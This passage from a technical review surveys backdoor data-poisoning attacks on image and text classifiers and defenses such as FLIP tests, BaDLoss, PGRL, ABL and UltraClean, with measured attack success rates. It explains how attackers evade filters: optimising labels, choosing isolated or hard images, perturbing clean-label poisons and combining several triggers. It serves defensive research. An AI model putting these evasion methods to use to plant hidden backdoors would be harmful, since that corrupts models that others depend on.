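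Jha and colleagues tested FLIP against three filters that search for unusual internal representations. With 1,000 changed labels, the attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time against activation clustering and 98.4% against a filter based on principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most. SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to stop poisoned examples from distorting its estimate of normal representations, reduced the success rate to 1.3%. With a different trigger, black-and-white patches in the four corners, SPECTRE reduced it from 99.5% to 0.7%.

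SPECTRE assumes that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones by their representations inside the network, and Adaptive Blend was designed to break that assumption. SPECTRE's success against FLIP, which changes only labels, therefore doesn't mean it is safe against an attacker who can also change images.

None of those three filters is a label-noise method. In the tests by Dey and Islam described earlier, confident learning reduced the attack's success by less than half, and checking labels against class averages worked well only when the two classes didn't resemble each other.

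Partial cleaning may help more against FLIP than against an ordinary backdoor. FLIP succeeded 54.9% of the time with 300 changed labels, but only 12.4% with 150. In the deletion test by Wang and colleagues, BadNets still succeeded 68.9% of the time with 32 of its images remaining. The comparison is rough because the 150 labels were the ones FLIP ranked highest, whereas a filter would leave the ones that are hardest for it to detect.

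FLIP also works best when the attacker knows most of the victim's training data. With 1,000 changed labels, its success rate was 96.6% when the attacker knew 80% of the training images, 62.5% with 40% and 15.7% with 20%. Knowing the network matters less, as labels optimised for a ResNet-32 still gave a success rate of 86.9% on a ResNet-18. But when the victim started from a large pretrained model and trained only its final layer, 1,500 changed labels gave only 40.2%. The success rate also depends on the trigger, and was 21.2% with 1,000 changed labels when the trigger was three altered pixels.

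The label changes in these experiments weren't optimised to pass a label check. An attacker could restrict FLIP to ambiguous images, such as dogs that resemble cats, which should make the errors harder to find. It is an open question how well the attack would work under that restriction.

Relabelling data with someone else's model can protect the labels only if the model's owner is honest, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in soft labels, which give a probability for every class. A student network trained on clean images with soft labels from an ordinary backdoored teacher learned almost none of the backdoor, and the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Jha and colleagues then tested a variant of the attack that optimises the soft labels themselves, and it succeeded 98.7% of the time on the same type of network.

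### Several attacks at once

Large datasets collected from the web may contain poisons from several people who don't know about one another. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) placed seven standard attacks in CIFAR-10 and six in a German traffic-sign dataset, each with its own target class. The attacks together poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 10% of the traffic-sign images. All but one of the attacks used wrong labels. The network learned the backdoors together without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy, which was 91.8% on CIFAR-10.

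A defense that assumes only one trigger, one target class or one unusual group of examples can fail when the dataset contains several attacks. This table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the attacks, when each attack was alone in the dataset and when all were present.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | Signs, alone | Signs, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
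| None | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |
| Delete the 15% with the lowest loss | 81.3 | 63.9 | 45.5 | 86.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 80.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6 | 81.1 | 9.7 | 89.2 |
| BaDLoss | 4.0 | 8.0 | 32.7 | 10.3 |

Neural Cleanse is the clearest example of a defense that can fail when the attacker knows it. It looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can trigger, so if many classes have such a pattern, none looks unusual. On traffic signs, it worked well with one attack but had no effect with six.

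The second row is a simplified version of ABL. Alex and colleagues found ABL's gradient ascent unstable, so they deleted the low-loss examples and retrained instead. On CIFAR-10 this failed even against single attacks, so the number of attacks doesn't explain the failure there. The number does seem to matter on traffic signs, where the patch attack's success rate rose from 2.0% when used alone to 92.8% when the other attacks were present.

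The original ABL might also fail against several triggers at once, since it isolates only 1% of the data. Examples of the trigger that the network learns fastest could fill that sample, and unlearning that trigger wouldn't necessarily remove the other backdoors. The text defense DPoE did handle a mixture of three triggers, but all three had the same purpose in a small classification task.

Combining attacks can also raise or lower their success rates. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1.0% of the time by itself and 93.1% alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that a patch in the same corner trained the network to respond to that part of the image. On CIFAR-10, adding the other attacks reduced the same trigger's success rate from 67.1% to 35.0%.

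### Looking for any unusual loss curve

The network learned some of these attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly. Poisons made by blending random noise into CIFAR-10 images were harder to learn than clean images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. A filter that removes only one end of the loss ranking would therefore miss some of the attacks.

BaDLoss, the defense proposed by Alex and colleagues, tries to catch both kinds:

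1. Add 250 verified clean images to the training data.
2. Train for 30 epochs and record every image's loss after each one, leaving out epochs where the average loss suddenly jumps.
3. Compare each image's sequence of losses with those of the verified images, and average its distance to the 50 closest.
4. Delete the 40% of images with the largest average distance and retrain from scratch.

BaDLoss deletes the 40% of images whose losses change least like those of verified images during training. It can catch images whose loss falls unusually fast or unusually slowly, so it depends much less on the type of attack. But deleting that much data lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 85.1% in tests with single attacks. On traffic signs, also with one attack at a time, noise blending still succeeded 67.3% of the time, so the method isn't reliable even against standard attacks.

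Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could choose the trigger and poisoning rate so that the poisons' loss curves match those of clean images. They didn't test such an attack.

### Does the attacker face a dilemma?

Together, the two kinds of filter seem to leave the attacker no good option. Low-loss isolation finds the poisoned examples if the network learns the trigger quickly, and small-loss selection discards them if it learns the trigger slowly. Li and colleagues add that an attack whose trigger isn't easy to learn must either become less effective or use many more poisoned examples.

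The attacker faces this dilemma only if the defender checks for both kinds of poison. The attacker can respond to small-loss selection alone by adding poisons or strengthening the trigger, and 150 ordinary patches were enough against ABL alone.

Poisons in the middle of the loss range can still pass both checks. In the toy model, suppose a = 1, so the clean loss is 0.31, and the defender discards everything with a loss below 0.2 or above 0.5. Poisons then pass both checks for any b between 1.43 and 2.51, and the attack works throughout that range because b exceeds a.

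In this model the attacker can still succeed but has to set b precisely, because the highest acceptable b is 1.75 times the lowest. Under Seddik and Seddik's formula for networks that learn their own features, b grows with the number of poisons and the fourth power of the trigger's strength. The attacker therefore has to get the number right to within a factor of 1.75 or the strength to within about 15%, which would be difficult without knowing the victim's network or training settings. But real clean images have a much wider range of losses, so a defender who wants to keep most of them would have to leave a wider gap.

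The patch at 0.3% may be a real example of this middle ground. Guo and colleagues report that after ten epochs of training, its poisons still tended to have a lower loss than clean images, so discarding the highest losses would probably have missed many of them. Yet ABL found hardly any among the lowest losses. The attack worked 99% of the time with 150 poisons, so an attack can be in the middle and still be effective. Shen and Sanghavi's trimmed loss did stop attacks with 250 poisons, but Shen and Sanghavi used smaller triggers and filtered repeatedly. The same number of poisons can evidently have higher or lower losses than the clean data, depending on the trigger and the training.

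### Testing both sides together

Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL), the defense proposed by Guo and colleagues, is the closest thing to a test of the dilemma. It covers both cases, although it measures distances between features instead of ranking losses. The defender supplies ten verified clean images per class and first trains the network on those alone. Two checks then run during training:

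- Label consistency averages the verified images' features to get a "prototype" for each class. The network trains on an image only if the image matches the prototype for its given label. The matching step spreads images roughly evenly over the classes, because otherwise an untrained network may assign almost all of them to one class.
- Weighted loss gives each image a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close its features are to the verified images with the same label. A negative weight makes the network unlearn the image until it no longer predicts the given label.

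The first check works if the network hasn't learned the trigger yet, and the second works if the poisons have already formed a separate group. The figures are again the percentage of poisons flagged, followed by the percentage of clean images flagged.

| Version | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive Blend, 5% | Adaptive Blend, 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label consistency only | 1 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 1 |
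| Weighted loss only | 98 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| Both (PGRL) | 99 / 2 | 100 / 3 | 96 / 3 | 86 / 2 |

Each check alone finds almost nothing in at least one of the four cases, but using both covers all four. This supports a weaker form of the dilemma, in which avoiding one check can expose an attack to another if the second check doesn't depend on the same assumption. With PGRL, the attack success rate was about 2% or less in every case, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%.

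Guo and colleagues then attacked PGRL with full knowledge of the method, the data and the network. They first tried to avoid both checks by combining correctly labelled poisons with cover samples, but the resulting backdoor was too weak to be useful, succeeding only 2% of the time even without a defense. They next trained a trigger generator against PGRL itself, still using correct labels. Its triggers fooled the defended network 66% of the time, but they also fooled a network that PGRL had trained on unpoisoned data 64% of the time, so the poisoning had added almost nothing. The generator had mostly found patterns that mislead ordinary classifiers, which data cleaning would not prevent.

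This attacker found no easy compromise for a backdoor, but one attempt by the defense's inventors doesn't prove that none exists. PGRL also depends on its verified images being clean.

### Results by type of defense

In the table below, "tested" means someone ran the attack against a defense of that type, and "inferred" means the expectation follows from how the defense works. "Untested" means the studies discussed above provide neither a test nor a clear basis for a prediction. "Own test" marks adaptive tests by the defense's inventors.

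| Defense | More or stronger poisons | Cover samples | Slow poisons | FLIP | Several attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small-loss selection | Fails (tested) | Probably holds (inferred) | Probably holds (inferred) | Weak ranking (tested) | Misses fast-learned ones (inferred) |
| Confident learning | Fails once its models learn the trigger (inferred) | Untested | Fails once its models learn the trigger (inferred) | Partial, with DINOv2 features (tested) | Untested |
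| Low-loss isolation: ABL, PIPD, HARVEY | ABL holds except at extreme rates (tested) | Fails (tested) | Probably fails (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) | Simplified ABL fails (tested) |
| Entropy coresets | Holds at a 5% rate (tested) | Holds (tested) | Holds against WaNet (tested) | Untested | Untested |
| Label checks on label-free features | Mixed (tested) | DBD holds on CIFAR-10 (tested) | Probably holds (inferred) | Depends on the classes (tested) | Untested |
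| ASD | Holds at 5%, fails at 0.3% (tested) | Fails (tested) | Holds (own test) | Untested | Untested |
| PGRL | Holds at 0.3% and 5% (tested) | Holds (tested) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| BaDLoss | Depends on the dataset (tested) | Untested | Fails if loss curves match clean ones (inferred) | Untested | Mostly holds (tested) |
| Side branch or second model | DPoE holds at 20% on text (tested) | Untested | Side branch holds (own test) | Untested | DPoE holds against three text triggers (tested) |
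| Outside model: VDC | Holds at about 1% and 9% (tested) | Probably holds (inferred) | Probably holds (inferred) | Probably finds clear errors (inferred) | Probably holds (inferred) |

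## Why do label checks fail when the poisoned labels are correct?

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that belong to the target class, so a label check has no mismatch to find. These attacks are harder to carry out because the network can learn to classify the images from their content without relying on the trigger.

### How the trigger becomes useful

The simplest attack with correct labels hardly works. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, restricted BadNets to images of the target class on CIFAR-10. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With wrong labels, about 75 poisoned images made the attack very effective.

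In the toy model, each poison pushes the trigger's margin b up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the poison's label. Suppose the network hasn't learned the trigger yet, and an easy picture's content adds a margin of a = 4 for its true class. If the picture's label is wrong, p is 0.018 and the push is 0.982. If the label is correct, p is 0.982 and the push is 0.018, about 55 times weaker.

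The attacker can strengthen the push by making the picture harder to classify, which lowers a. Turner and colleagues did this in two ways before adding the trigger. The first is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image that raises the loss of a separately trained network as much as possible within a set limit. At their limit, a change spread evenly over the image averages about 5 brightness levels out of 255. The second uses a generative network to move the picture partway towards an image from another class. They kept both changes small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label.

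With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisons gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The generative method was weaker, possibly because it produces blurry pictures. A blurry picture has a margin near zero, so training can fit it with a small b, which can't outweigh the content of a clear picture later. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so b has to grow large enough to overcome it. A test with random noise supports this explanation: adding a little noise to the poisons usually strengthened the attack, and adding a lot weakened it.

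Data augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but copying the trigger to all four corners made the attack work again. Turner and colleagues also made the trigger much fainter in the training images and used the full-strength version on test images. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger almost always succeeded.

Other attacks change the trigger instead of the picture. SIG adds its wave pattern to target-class images without perturbing them first, and the attacker can use a stronger wave after training. Narcissus, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, optimises the trigger on a substitute network until that network associates it with the target class, so b starts above zero in the toy model.

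### Choosing pictures that are already hard

An attacker can also look for images that are difficult without alteration. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who supplies the images for one class and sees none of the others. The attacker computes features with a public pretrained network, measures each image's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the class, and adds the trigger to the most isolated images. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class.

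| Trigger | Random images | Isolated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 30.8% | 90.0% |
| Blended | 28.9% | 47.7% |
| SIG | 50.3% | 81.7% |

An attacker who can see the whole dataset can make the attack more effective by choosing which images to poison. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of choosing 500 CIFAR-10 images for a BadNets trigger. The attack's success rate was 37.2% with randomly chosen images, 52.7% with the highest-loss images, and 71.7% with the images that a network most often learned and then forgot. The rate was highest, at 82.1%, when the selection also took into account which wrong classes the network confused each image with.

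### What a perfect label checker would find

Even an expert who never mistook an image's class would confirm the label "bird" on a picture of a bird with a small patch in the corner, because the label is correct. VDC's outside model should likewise confirm that the picture shows a bird.

Deleting mislabelled images can raise the poisoning rate. If 50,000 images include 5,000 ordinary label errors and 500 clean-label poisons, a perfect checker deletes the 5,000 errors and none of the poisons, so the poisoning rate rises from 1.00% to 1.11%. Relabelling doesn't help either, because a clean-label poison already has its true label.

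Small-loss selection has a similar problem. In a clean-label poison, the content and the trigger both support the given label, so the toy model's loss is ln(1 + e^(−a−b)). This is below the clean loss, ln(1 + e^(−a)), for every positive b. With a = 1, the clean loss is 0.31 and the poisons have these losses:

| Trigger margin b | Dirty-label poison | Clean-label poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
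| 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A dirty-label poison has a high loss at first, but in this version of the model a clean-label poison never does. It starts with the same loss as an ordinary image and then becomes easier to fit, so a filter that discards high-loss examples always ranks it among those to keep.

### Low-loss isolation still works

A defense can use the same low loss to detect the poisoned examples. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the examples whose loss falls fastest and then trains the network to unlearn them, and neither step requires a wrong label. Li and colleagues tested it against SIG and a label-consistent attack in the style of Turner and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

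| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defense | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIG | 10% | 99.46% | 0.09% |
| Label-consistent | 10% | 99.83% | 0% |
| SIG | 1% | 62.13% | 0.01% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 54.39% | 0% |

The defense did better here than against the dirty-label attacks in the same study. One possible reason is that unlearning has to go further when the labels are correct. To stop the network from predicting "bird" for a triggered truck labelled "bird", training only has to bring b below a, but for a triggered bird it has to bring b below −a, which makes the trigger evidence against the target class. Clean accuracy with the defense was still 88.27% for SIG and 89.03% for the label-consistent attack, so unlearning real target-class images did little visible damage.

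The 10% results are hard to interpret because 10% of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images, the size of the whole target class. Li and colleagues don't discuss this. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image in a class, the network came to rely on it and misclassified that class whenever the trigger was absent. Li and colleagues' undefended networks had a clean accuracy of about 84%, about the same as under dirty-label attacks, which suggests they weren't misclassifying a whole class. The 1% results don't have this problem because 500 poisoned images are only a tenth of the class.

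An attacker may need fewer than 500 poisons. Turner and colleagues' attack worked on half of the classes with 75, and low-loss isolation has failed against dirty-label attacks when there were few poisons. SIG on traffic signs was also more resistant, with a success rate of 5.13% after the defense.

### Could a high-loss filter catch the hard examples?

Clean-label poisons can have a high loss when attackers perturb images or choose difficult ones, because their content is then harder to classify than that of other images. If a perturbation lowers an image's margin from 1 to −1, its loss becomes ln(1 + e^(1−b)), the same as for the dirty-label poison in the table above. This loss starts at 1.31 and stays above the clean loss until b passes 2, so a filter could remove the image early in training even though its label is correct.

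The closest measurement suggests that any early period of high loss on the poisoned images is short or absent in practice. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 perturbed and triggered images of cars during ordinary training. It was similar to the loss on clean images throughout, and often much lower, so a filter that removed the examples with the highest typical training loss would have kept most of them. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high, so the network was relying on the trigger rather than the content. The experiment did not test small-loss selection, which might keep the network from learning the trigger by discarding some of the poisons at the start.

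The attacker can also avoid poisoning the examples that a loss-based filter is most likely to remove. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) train a substitute model and use it to choose which correctly labelled texts should receive the trigger. Their "Minimum" strategy chooses the texts that the substitute considers least likely to belong to the target class. A text with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 before the trigger is added, so it would be an obvious candidate for removal. Their "Above50" strategy chooses texts with a probability just above 0.5, so the loss is at most 0.69. "Minimum" was generally more effective, so avoiding a high-loss filter may make the attack less successful. In the image experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, the highest-loss images were not the best choice for the attacker.

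A defender with a clean reference model could apply a stricter test. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 verified images and used it to rank a training set with 100 mislabelled BadNets poisons among 50,000 images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, while random inspection of 300 images would have found fewer than one on average. The same classifier would probably also give a high loss to images with an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker designed the perturbation to raise the loss of a separate network. A person reviewing the flagged images would see a bird labelled "bird" and put it back. Automatic deletion could remove some poisons that a human expert would approve, along with good images that are merely unusual.

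### When other networks judge the labels

Jin and colleagues' method, in which networks trained on separate groups of the data vote on one another's labels, comes close to such a test. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, two with adversarial perturbations and two without. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the network assigned to their true class. Without a defense, accuracy on clean images was about 87%.

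| Attack | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed, 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Perturbed, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Not perturbed, 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Not perturbed, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Jin and colleagues' method removed almost all of the trigger's effect in the two attacks with perturbations, but less of it in the other two. This fits how the method votes. A network that hasn't learned the trigger may classify a perturbed image of a bird as a frog, so it votes against the label. Without the perturbation, the network classifies the image as a bird and votes for the label, as a human expert would. The comparison covers only four attacks, so the pattern could have another cause, such as how the method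 forms its groups.

Khaddaj and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks can get past their method, because it assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network with clean data. A correctly labelled picture of a bird with a patch on it can still help a network recognize birds, so a network trained on such pictures could pass the vote.

*HaS-Nets* (2020), a selection-based defense, also weakened a label-consistent attack without relying on wrong labels. With a quarter of the target class poisoned, the defense cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 61% to 11% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The backdoor failed altogether when the attacker used weaker perturbations.

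### Checking what happens when the trigger disappears

The perturbed poisons have another weakness, which Turner and colleagues' loss curves reveal. The network gets them right with the trigger and wrong without it. Zhao and Lao, in *UltraClean*, use a related property to find poisons without judging their labels at all:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisons.
2. Make two smoothed copies of every training image. One replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings, and the other with the median of the pixels nearby.
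3. Calculate how much the network's predictions change.
4. Delete the images with the largest changes and train a new network on the rest.

The score in step 3 is

s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁,

where v is the list of predicted probabilities for the original image, v₁ and v₂ are the lists for the smoothed copies, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0 to 4. Suppose smoothing damages the trigger on a perturbed bird, so that the probability of "bird" falls from 0.98 to 0.30 in both copies and the rest goes to other classes. The score is then 4 × 0.68 = 2.72. An ordinary bird whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90 scores only 0.20.

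Zhao and Lao tested the method on a label-consistent attack with 2,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were four times the limit that Turner and colleagues set so that the labels would stay plausible.

| Share of data deleted | Poisons found | Poisons left | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 99.98% | 87.73% |
| 10% | 88.80% | 224 | 74.95% | 87.29% |
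| 20% | 94.65% | 107 | 52.94% | 86.66% |
| 30% | 97.40% | 52 | 1.59% | 85.00% |

The ranking is good, but the attack kept working until very few poisoned examples remained. Deleting 30% of the data lowered clean accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points here and by less than 0.1 in a test on unpoisoned data.

The method also worked on ImageNet against the hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images look like the target class but have internal features like those of triggered images from another class. Only 400 of more than a million training images were poisoned. Deleting 4% of the data removed 83.5% of the poisoned images and reduced the attack's success rate from 48% to zero.

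The method had more difficulty with SIG. On traffic signs, it found 39.9% of the poisons when it deleted 30% of the data, only slightly better than chance. SIG's smooth wave probably survives the smoothing better than a sharp patch does. The attack's success rate still fell from 51.5% to 1.9%, with 89 poisons left and clean accuracy down by about 7 points. Zhao and Lao suggest, for another attack, that the poisons their method removes may matter more to the backdoor than the ones it misses, which could also explain this result. In separate tests where the defender already knew the target class, SIG still succeeded 61.9% of the time for one sign and 55.3% for another.

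Zhao and Lao also tested an attacker who makes the label-consistent perturbations smaller to avoid detection. This attack succeeded against the defense 21.6% to 47.6% of the time, depending on the settings. They consider this a good result, but the defense did far better in their main tests with adversarial perturbations, where the attack succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and a careful attacker would prefer the smaller perturbations.

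Smoothing is useful only for finding poisoned images. When Zhao and Lao trained a network on a BadNets dataset in which they had smoothed every image, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. The network could learn the link between the patch and the target label from what remained of the patch.

### Is there always something to detect?

All the defenses that worked here rely on a property of the trigger, such as how quickly the network learns it or how easily smoothing damages it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that defenses have to do this, because nothing in the data separates a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. They support the claim with examples rather than a general proof.

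In one experiment, computer-generated hats were pasted onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, and the label "cat" was kept. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added to them. The training pictures are plausible and their labels are correct. A real collection of photographs might contain many cats in hats, and a network trained on it could learn the same rule.

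Classifiers can also learn trigger-like features from unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". Someone who knew this could exploit these features as they would a planted trigger.

Wrong labels are a useful clue because the defender can check them against a standard from outside the training set. Anyone can see that a truck isn't a deer, whatever the network has learned. In a clean-label attack the labels pass this check, so the defender has to assume something else about what a poison looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can try to violate each such assumption. For example, a defense that expects small triggers could miss a hat used as a trigger.

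To decide which features to remove, a defender needs to know what the classifier is supposed to use, and neither the labels nor the losses contain that information. A classifier that calls a dog in a hat a cat has a fault worth removing, no matter who put the hats in the training images. But antlers are good evidence that an animal is a deer, so deleting every deer with antlers would make the classifier worse.

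Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the network's average score on examples with the feature when k training examples contain it. If one more triggered image greatly improves the network's performance on other triggered images, the trigger is strong. The advantage of this assumption is that an attack can't easily violate it and still work, since the score has to rise somewhere between no poisons and all of them.

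To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack, most of them on random halves of the data. They then searched for groups of images that strongly improve the network's performance on one another, and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups. Removing these images kept accuracy on triggered images at about 84% or more in all four attacks in the table above, including the one with 10% unperturbed poisons that the other methods handled badly. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points.

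The estimate can fail when there are too many poisoned images. In a dirty-label test at a 5% rate, half of the data contained so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know in advance which share to use.
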